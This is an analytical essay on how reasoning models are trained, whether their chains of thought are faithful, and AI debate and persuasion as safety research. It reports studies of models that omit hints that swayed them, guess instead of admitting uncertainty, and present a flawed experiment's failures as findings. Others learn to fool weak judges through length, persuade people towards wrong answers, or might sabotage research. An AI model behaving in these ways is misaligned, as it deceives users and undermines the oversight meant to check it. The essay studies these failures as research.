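A useful habit can spread even if training does not reward the habit itself. Suppose a model is trained in an even simpler way, by learning to imitate its own successes. At first it checks its work in 10 per cent of its attempts, and it succeeds in 40 per cent of the attempts with checking and 20 per cent of those without. Out of 100 attempts, 4 succeed with checking and 18 without, so the model checked its work in 4 of its 22 successes, or 18 per cent. The odds of checking double in every round, from 1:9 to 2:9, 4:9, 8:9 and 16:9, so after four rounds the model checks its work 64 per cent of the time. But a habit that never appeared in the model's own attempts could not spread this way.

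### Whether such a model aims at truth

If a trait's function is the effect that explains why it persisted, then a reasoning model's habits fairly clearly function to produce answers that match an answer key. Training kept them because they had that effect. Those answers are true when the key is right, but keys are sometimes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test for AI models. In 16 of them, the reference answer was wrong or physically impossible. Training a model on these questions would reward it for repeating the mistakes.

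Philosophers have a similar puzzle about frogs, which snap at any small dark thing that moves. It is hard to say whether the reflex is for catching flies or for catching small dark things, because in a pond they are mostly the same. The difference between two such targets can matter more with AI models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is good at producing "what an AI grader will regard highly", which may not be what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, but one would expect such a gap wherever a grader's judgment is used in place of the truth.

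McHugh and Way propose a different criterion, on which a reasoner aims at truth if it is sensitive to whether its steps lead from truths to truths and corrects itself when they don't. Reasoning models often abandon a step that fails, so they seem to have some of this sensitivity. But the reward gives them no incentive to admit that they haven't found an answer. Suppose a model's best guess has only a 5 per cent chance of being right. If it presents the guess in the required format, its expected reward is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. If it writes in the same format that it could not find an answer, it gets 0.1. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the guess has any chance of being right. With a reward based on Brier's penalty, the model would instead get the highest expected reward by stating its actual confidence.

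*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) tested models on pairs of engineering problems, one sound and one with a flaw that made it impossible. On one set of 29 pairs, Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 25 of the impossible problems and only 3 of the sound ones, so it was sensitive to contradictions. But models could also notice the flaw and still report a solution. An engineer who saw that the specifications for a bridge contradicted each other and handed in a design anyway would not be trying to get the design right. A reward for guessing could explain why models do this, but so could other parts of their training.

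The hardest question is whether a model intends to find the truth. A chain of thought may contain the sentence "I need to get this right", but that is evidence of an intention only if the sentence affects the reasoning that follows. Researchers could test this by deleting the sentence and seeing whether the model still checks its work. People can judge the quality of a model's reasoning without knowing whether it has intentions, just as they can judge the quality of a knife, which has none.

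### Conversation in the chain of thought

Kim and colleagues studied what reasoning models do differently when they solve problems. They looked for signs of argument partly because of Mercier and Sperber's theory. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary models. Two of the ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B, allowed a close comparison because they came from the same base models as the reasoning models.

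Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched all the six models' output for four kinds of conversational behaviour: asking a question and answering it, switching to another perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. After accounting for length, DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought were 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3's to contain a question and answer, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. DeepSeek-R1 showed more of this behaviour on harder problems. On one chemistry problem, it interrupted its reasoning with "But here, it's cyclohexa-1,3-diene, not benzene", while DeepSeek-V3 continued without interruption to the wrong answer, "8 is a reasonable estimate".

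These are only correlations, so Kim and colleagues also intervened inside a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. They used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of "features", each of which tends to be active in a recognisable kind of text. One feature is active at words such as "Oh!" that show surprise or realisation, and about two thirds of the passages that activate it are conversations. When the researchers strengthened this feature, the model's accuracy on 1,024 Countdown puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent. Weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

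Strengthening a random conversational feature helped by only about 4 percentage points more than strengthening a random non-conversational one, so most of the benefit seems to come from surprise in particular. After a model writes "Oh!", a correction is a likely continuation. Strengthening the surprise feature also led to nearly six more explicit checks per puzzle, but in the researchers' statistical model, checking and similar strategies account for less than a quarter of the improvement.

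The training runs applied the reward described above to a model with three billion parameters. At first it solved almost no Countdown puzzles, but after 250 rounds it solved about 58 per cent. The training did not reward conversation, but the model's written reasoning increasingly included questions to itself and disagreements with itself. After 40 rounds the reasoning was still a mechanical list of combinations. By round 120 it referred to the model as "we" and included remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". Reconciliation between the different perspectives in the reasoning hardly increased, so they mostly remained in conflict.

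In another experiment, Kim and colleagues first trained some copies of the model to imitate dialogues in which several characters solve a problem, and others to imitate a single voice solving the same problems. Both kinds of example ended in correct answers. They then trained all the copies on Countdown. After 40 rounds, the copies that had learned from dialogues solved about 38 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 28 per cent for those that had learned from monologues. With a different model, the figures after 150 rounds were 40 and 18 per cent. However, a copy of the first model that had seen neither kind of example eventually caught up with the dialogue-trained copies.

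Newer models have far surpassed all of these, and the best current ones may reason differently.

### Whether the models learned this from people

Mercier and Sperber asked why an ability to reach new conclusions alone would take the form of a conversation, when computer programs that reasoned alone did not. Some programs now reason in this form, by questioning themselves. Their self-questioning became more common because it led to right answers, and they had nobody to persuade. This favours Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran's suggestion that reasoning could resemble a conversation and still have the function of reaching new conclusions.

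But the models may reason in dialogue only because they learned from human conversations. Their training text includes forums, interviews and lessons in which people ask questions, object and correct mistakes. Rewards can only reinforce what a model already sometimes writes, so training may have selected the most useful kind of human talk. In that case the study confirms that habits from human discussion help to solve problems, as the experiments with groups had shown, but it can't explain why people evolved those habits.

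Some of the behaviour may not be conversational. Gemini's instructions gave "Wait, that can't be right" as an example of a conflict between perspectives, but a chess program does much the same thing when it abandons a bad line of play and tries another, and it isn't a society. The comparison between dialogues and monologues is better evidence that the conversational form matters. But the dialogues may have contained more corrected mistakes than the monologues, and the models could have learned from those. A fairer comparison would use monologues with as many corrected mistakes.

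The study therefore gives the argumentative theory little support. A more informative experiment would train a model on text without any dialogue and then reward it for correct answers. If the model still learned to question itself, conversation would be a natural form for solitary reasoning, and the fact that human thought resembles conversation would be poor evidence that reasoning evolved for argument.

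Models could also help test Mercier and Sperber's explanation of myside bias. They think people can safely be one-sided and lazy because somebody else will object. A model that works alone has nobody to object, so rewarding it for accuracy should discourage one-sidedness. Researchers could train one copy of a model alone and another with a partner that catches its mistakes, rewarding the pair for their joint answer. If only the second copy became lazy and one-sided, that would show that the division of labour Mercier and Sperber describe can produce the bias.

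### Whether the chain of thought gives the real reasons

Training on correct answers does not reward a model for giving its real reasons. Its chain of thought might be a rationalisation of an answer it reached in another way, even though the chain comes before the answer and so looks like the reasons for it.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open-weight reasoning models acknowledge the hints that influence their answers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor believed this option was correct, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain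 of thought acknowledged the hint.

Text hints influenced the models in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of them. The rate varied by model from 40 to 90 per cent, and a model's size made little difference. The chain of thought acknowledged hints presented as a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, hints attributed to a professor 54 per cent, and hints presented as the model's own earlier answer only 36 per cent.

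These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgement. Young also used a second method, which searched for key phrases first and sent only the unclear cases to AI judges. It gave an overall rate of 83 per cent, and raised the rate for the professor's hint from 54 per cent to 97. A chain of thought containing "The professor believes it's B, but let me work it out" would pass the phrase search but might fail Claude's test, which was whether the answer depended on the hint.

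Some of the models may also have had nothing to acknowledge, because small changes in a prompt can change an answer by accident. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so the study can't separate accidents from influence. As a rough guide, the weakest hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, produced 186 switches. If 186 of the switches for every other hint were also accidents, and none of those chains mentioned the hint, excluding them would raise the acknowledgement rate from 36 to about 50 per cent (231 out of 464) for the supposed earlier answer and from 79 to 84 per cent for the stolen key. The difference between the two hints would shrink but still be large.

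Most users read the final answer and not the chain of thought. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for mentions of the hint in 10,506 cases where it had changed the answer:

| | Final answer mentions the hint | Final answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

People also leave out what influenced them. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair furthest to the right. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons. They seem to have been rationalising sincerely, unaware that position mattered. The 11.8 per cent of cases in which the hint appears nowhere look most like this.

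The 55.4 per cent are different because the hint appears in the working and is missing only from the final answer. They are more like a pupil who looks at a neighbour's answer and then writes out a solution as if she had found it herself. The comparison may be unfair to the models, since a final answer is normally shorter than the working and the models were not asked where the answer came from. People often leave out a source without meaning to deceive anyone, and most of Mercier's participants left it out when they passed on an expert's answer.

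Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the kind of hint. Young cites a study in which Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 hints on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 95 per cent of the harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. When a hint is helpful, the model can justify the answer in other ways, so it may find a good argument and present only that. A person who gets a tip and then sees why it is right may do the same.

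Checking what a chain of thought mentions can show that it is incomplete, but not which parts of it produced the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this more directly, in an experiment Young also describes, by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes and checking whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after the researchers introduce a mistake into a crucial step, that step did not produce the answer. Answers depended on the chain much more on some tasks than on others.

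A historian could still use a chain of thought that did not give the model's real reasons. A sound argument about the Haymarket bomb would still be sound if the model had produced it after reaching its conclusion, and she could check it against the documents. But she could not use the chain of thought to predict how the model would treat the next case. If the model had actually followed a hint in her question, it might argue for a different suspect if she hinted at one.

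### Testing for understanding

Teachers can test understanding with a few well-chosen questions because they know how pupils tend to go wrong. A pupil who can explain a rule usually doesn't break it right afterwards. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues pointed out that this assumption may fail for language models, and they called the result "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of Russian legend. For example, a model might correctly explain that the first and third lines of a verse should rhyme, then write a verse in which they don't. Its explanation would not be evidence that it understands the rule, as the same explanation would be for a person.

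Exams designed for people would still work on models if models failed on the same questions as people. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found some such agreement on 160 problems about finding the best explanation for something. People were right 85 per cent of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right, and 49 per cent of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong. The paper plausibly argues that models which had memorised the problems would have got nearly all of them right, but the models could have learned typical human mistakes from human writing.

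Researchers can look beyond a model's answers by asking it to judge other solutions. *PotARCin* (2026) did this with puzzles in which the solver has to work out an abstract rule from examples. On one set of puzzles, all the models did clearly better than a strategy of calling every solution wrong. On another set, Gemini 3.1 Pro barely beat this strategy and MiniMax M2.5 did worse. The models generally had the most trouble detecting mistakes that people had made.

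Another way is to vary the question. The woman who knew only that the moon causes the tides could not have said what would happen if it were nearer, and somebody who has only memorised an answer should have similar trouble when the question changes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, grouped into sets of four variants. Most people find the questions easy; one asks how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

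Part of this drop is arithmetic. If a model is right 97 per cent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 89 per cent of the time (0.97⁴). An adult who understands addition will also make occasional mistakes when adding long columns of figures. Solving the same three variants every time and failing the fourth every time would be better evidence that a model lacks understanding. Visual perception also accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and a model that misreads a picture may still understand the question. The exam by Kelly and colleagues is therefore better evidence of how reliable models are than of how well they understand, although people who depend on a model need both reliability and understanding.

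Research tasks test something closer to understanding, because they require working out what a result means. The research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work and graded them by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The percentage was correct, but anyone who understood the experiment would have asked why so many answers were missing.

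Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in the next round met the standard for employees. The models relied on their first attempts, struggled to pick out the key findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Training on correct answers may do little to prevent this, because there is no answer key for which of fifty results matters most.

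The models' preference for their own work looks like myside bias, but it may just be a preference for their own writing style. Epoch could test this with the trick Trouche and colleagues used on their participants, showing a model its own report under someone else's name and a person's report under the model's name. If the preference is myside bias, the model should choose the person's report, but if it is about style, the model should still choose its own.

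## Argument and persuasion by AI systems

Developers can reward a model for correct answers only if they have an answer key, and nobody has one for questions such as who was responsible for the Haymarket bomb. They can ask people to judge the model's answers instead, but then training rewards whatever people approve of, including convincing mistakes. One proposed remedy is to have a second AI system argue against the first.

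### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers train a separate model to predict these preferences, then train the main model to produce answers that the separate model scores highly. The method works well when people can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Suppose they often can't, and suppose a model can answer hard questions in either a plain or a confident style. Its plain answers are right 60 per cent of the time, and people approve of 90 per cent of the right ones and 20 per cent of the wrong ones. Its confident answers are right 50 per cent of the time, and people approve of 95 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones.

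| Share of all answers | Plain style | Confident style |
|---|---|---|
| Right and approved | 54% | 47.5% |
| Wrong and approved | 8% | 30% |
| All approved | 62% | 77.5% |

Training on approval favours the confident style, although that style produces more mistakes. Approval also becomes a less reliable sign that an answer is right, because 87 per cent of approved plain answers are right, compared with only 61 per cent of approved confident ones.

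*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues, first published in 2024, as evidence that training on human feedback can encourage convincing answers with factual flaws. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) describes related work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people tend to prefer answers that match their own views and sometimes choose a flattering answer over a correct one.

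Dönmez and Falenska took posts from Change My View, an online forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and had three older models write replies. Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like "I understand your perspective". Human replies that had changed the poster's mind seldom did this. Yet when crowdworkers compared these human replies with the models' replies, they judged the model's more likely to change the poster's mind in 83 per cent of cases. Nobody had tested the models' replies on the posters, so the result shows what readers approve of, which may differ from what persuades them.

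### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A person then picks as the winner the system that gave the most true and useful information. If the question is where to go on holiday, one system might say Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The traveller might not have thought of either point but can judge both.

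Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how far such a game could extend a judge's abilities. There are 172 primes up to 1,024. Suppose a debater claims there are 173, and her opponent makes her say how many are in each half of the range. The true figures are 97 and 75, so if hers add up to 173, at least one is too high. Her opponent picks a half where her figure is too high and makes her divide it again. After ten halvings, they are arguing about a single number, such as 1,001, that she has to claim is prime. The judge only needs to check some additions and see that 1,001 is 7 × 143. Thirty halvings are enough for the numbers up to a billion.

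If both debaters played perfectly, a judge who can do only a feasible ("polynomial") amount of computation could settle any problem in the class PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a feasible amount of memory, though it may need an extremely long time. But the honest debater may have to do an enormous amount of computation to know which half contains the mistake. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed new rules under which the honest side can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent that does far more.

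The proposal depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Mercier and Sperber's theory offers some support for this, because in a debate each debater argues for one side and a judge with no stake in the answer evaluates the arguments.

But the assumption requires more of listeners than the argumentative theory does. Listeners only had to gain from arguing on average for it to evolve, and the people trying to persuade them were no cleverer than the listeners themselves. Debate works as a training method only if the honest side can beat the most convincing lie that a highly capable system can find. Irving and colleagues also worried about judges who already believe something false, since the honest side's reply may depend on a premise that the judge rejects.

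*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) suggests that debate may amplify both a judge's ability and her biases. A judge who can follow good arguments would reach conclusions she could not have reached alone, while a strongly biased judge would reward debaters for exploiting her bias. If so, debate would work only with judges above some level of ability.

### When debate helps the judge

The first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture and argued for different digits by revealing one pixel at a time to a third program, the judge. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59 per cent of the digits. When an honest program and a lying one chose the pixels, the judge was right 89 per cent of the time. This improvement depended partly on making the liar name its digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to do so and won if the judge chose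 any wrong digit, the honest program won only 74 per cent of the games. The liar also had to reveal real pixels, whereas a debater using words can invent facts.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that in early experiments, debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve judges' answers to questions about a text. According to Carro and colleagues, later studies found that debate helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, but a 2024 study found no consistent benefit when everyone had the same information. Some of the earlier success may therefore have come from debaters quoting useful passages rather than from judges evaluating arguments better.

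Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, withheld no information from their judges. A strong model solved programming or logic problems, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. They tried five pairings of models and scored the judges on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. In three pairings, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points, compared with letting the solver argue for its own answer, though in one of these the gain was only 7 points with a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

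In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge checked the solution much less often when there was a critic. The judge relied on the critic's objection when it should have tested it against the problem. With only five pairings, Elasky and colleagues can't separate these two explanations from each other or from general differences in ability. They also found that removing the rebuttals, in which the two sides answer each other, had no measurable effect, so one independent objection seems to have provided nearly all the benefit.

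People can learn from debates too, though the gains so far are modest. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. After a debate, participants were right 58 per cent of the time, only a little better than chance. They were more accurate when they were confident. They made about a quarter of their post-debate judgments with at least 85 per cent confidence, and 75 per cent of those were right. How the debaters argue also matters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that devices such as jargon, extra length and fallacies moved 369 people's verdicts on detective stories by an average of 8.6 points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

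### Training models to debate

The experiments described so far measured how well judges decide, not what models learn when they are rewarded for winning debates. Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its solution. In a second version, they also trained the same model to write critiques and rewarded it for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. A third version used an answer key to reward correct answers directly. In the other two, the researchers used the key only to measure the results.

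| What the training rewarded | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's approval | 72.6% |
| The judge's approval after a critique | 74.7% |
| A correct answer | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between rewarding the judge's approval and rewarding correct answers. More importantly, it kept accuracy near its peak for much longer as training continued. Without it, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Staying near the peak matters because developers without an answer key cannot see when accuracy has peaked and so do not know when to stop training.

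But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words, which also stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes in full. They think debaters will usually learn to fool the judge unless the designers restrict them. If so, lying is not always harder than refuting a lie, and which is easier depends partly on the rules of the debate.

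### Several models discussing a question

Developers also let several models discuss a question to find a better answer, with no judge. These discussions resemble those of the groups that solved Wason's card puzzle, but with models most of the benefit seems to come from having several answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) reports that taking the most common answer raised one small model's average accuracy on seven tests from 72 to 77 per cent, and another's from 62 to 72. It concludes that voting accounts for most of the gains credited to debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) also found that debate was only slightly better than voting on average, because it spoiled many right answers as well as correcting wrong ones.

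Majority voting works when right answers are common. If five models each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will be right 68 per cent of the time. If each has only a 10 per cent chance, which is Mercier and Sperber's estimate for people on the card puzzle, a majority will be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Human groups solved that puzzle because a minority with a good argument could persuade the majority. On problems like this, discussion could help models far more than voting, provided they also follow the better argument rather than the majority.

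Carro and colleagues tested something close to this with panels of seven AI judges. They told some judges to start with a true belief about the topic and others with a false one. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 17 per cent of the time but corrected a wrong one only 9 per cent of the time. On panels that mixed different models, they gave up a right answer 11 per cent of the time and corrected a wrong one 28 per cent of the time. So the mixed panels tended to move towards the truth and the uniform ones away from it. This fits the argumentative theory's claim that discussion works best among people who disagree, though the instructions may have made some false beliefs unusually hard to correct.

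### How persuasive AI models are

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid if they succeeded in persuading. Of the 1,242 participants, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The others chatted with a partner, either Claude or another participant, who tried to steer them to the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and to the wrong answer on the rest. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

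| Quiz takers who chose the partner's answer | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| When it was right | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than human partners whether it argued for the right or the wrong answer, but its advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong one. Since each question had only two answers, people who rejected a wrong suggestion chose the right answer. If partners argued for the right answer half the time, quiz takers would have got about 71 per cent of the questions right with Claude and 75 per cent with a human partner. Quiz takers could still tell good advice from bad with Claude, but less well than with a human partner.

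AI models do not seem to need a detailed understanding of their listeners to persuade them. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model o3 and human participants to win support for a policy by choosing which facts to reveal. The listener was at first a program that responded only to relevant facts. o3 did very well when it could see what the program knew and wanted, but no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking. People did moderately well in both conditions. When the listeners were people, o3 was more persuasive than the human persuaders, clearly so when it could see what the listeners knew and wanted. Moore and colleagues suggest that human listeners, unlike the program, were open to rhetoric and inclined to cooperate.

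Persuasive AI can also help people give up false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, which Dönmez and Falenska describe, people who believed conspiracy theories discussed them with GPT-4 Turbo, which offered evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by 20 per cent. This supports Mercier's claim that people can recognise good arguments against their own views. It also shows the value of an arguer that, unlike a pamphlet, can answer each objection as it comes up.

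### Persuading other models

Models that write out their reasoning are more persuasive to other models and harder to persuade. In *Reasoning or Rambling*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk one another out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. Persuaders' success rate rose by an average of 21 percentage points when they shared their written reasoning. Listening models were up to 10 points less likely to give in if they reasoned before answering.

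Much of the persuaders' advantage had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Zhao and colleagues replaced it with other text, usually of the same length:

| What the persuader added to its message | Listeners who adopted the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning about the question | 32.4% |

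Random text worked nearly as well as reasoning, and repetition worked better. Content still had some effect, since another model's reasoning, which might contradict the message, made the models less likely to give in. But they treated length as a sign of a good argument, whereas people would hardly accept an answer because a page of random symbols came with it. This bias toward length is a serious weakness in an AI judge, and the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues won their debates by exploiting it.

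### Whether human vigilance is enough

People screen what they hear partly by judging the speaker. Confidence, fluency and technical vocabulary are useful signs that a person knows a subject, because they are hard to keep up without knowledge. A language model can produce them on any subject, whether or not its answer is right. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people partly by expressing more conviction than the human persuaders did. People who give reasons also risk their reputations if those reasons turn out to be bad. A chatbot loses nothing in a conversation when a user catches a mistake, although its developer's reputation might suffer if enough users share the mistakes they find.

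The other way to screen a message is to check its content, but a system that can search through many arguments may find one that passes. Suppose a listener detects 99 out of 100 false arguments. A speaker who thinks of one has a 1 per cent chance of fooling her. A system that can generate 300 and test them on a good simulation of her has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), if the chances are independent. Training on approval is a similar search, even if nobody intends to deceive, because it keeps whatever the judges approved. Vigilance that was good enough for arguments between equals may therefore fail against such a system.

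Most of the misleading suggestions in the quiz still failed, and people became less willing to follow Claude as the quiz went on, though not less willing to follow human partners. They seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable. But users couldn't learn this about a system that was right about everything they could check and wrong only about things they couldn't. An honest critic as capable as the system could search for the flaws they would miss, as long as they could recognise a flaw once it was pointed out.

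### What designers should reward

The results of Kenton and colleagues show that rewarding correct answers is best when an answer key exists. But this reward does not train a model to explain its answers honestly, so developers who want good explanations have to reward them separately.

For questions without an answer key, designers could reward explanations that people can check. Elasky and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Kirchner and colleagues, who trained models to write solutions that a small model could evaluate. An explanation with tidy steps and plenty of references may only look easy to check, so somebody has to check some of it before giving the reward. This need not take long. If a tenth of the citations in a long report about the Haymarket bomb are false, a historian who looks up 20 at random has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one false citation (1 − 0.9²⁰).

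Random checks are good at finding common faults but not a single fatal one, such as a misread date that the whole case depends on. To catch such an error, the historian needs a critic that can identify what to check. The experiments suggest rewarding critics for objections that prove correct when checked, not just for persuading the judge. Training critics this way may be difficult. When Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to help train a critic, it was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge's decisions were erratic and hard to change.

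Even successful debate training would not be enough to make a system trustworthy. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) considers an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. To rely on debate, the company would have to show that the system had become good at debating, that being good at debating meant being mostly honest, that the system would stay honest once in use, and that its work could tolerate occasional errors. Debate also doesn't expose mistakes that both debaters share. If two systems had learned the same mistake about the Haymarket bomb from the same books, both would repeat it and the historian would hear no objection.
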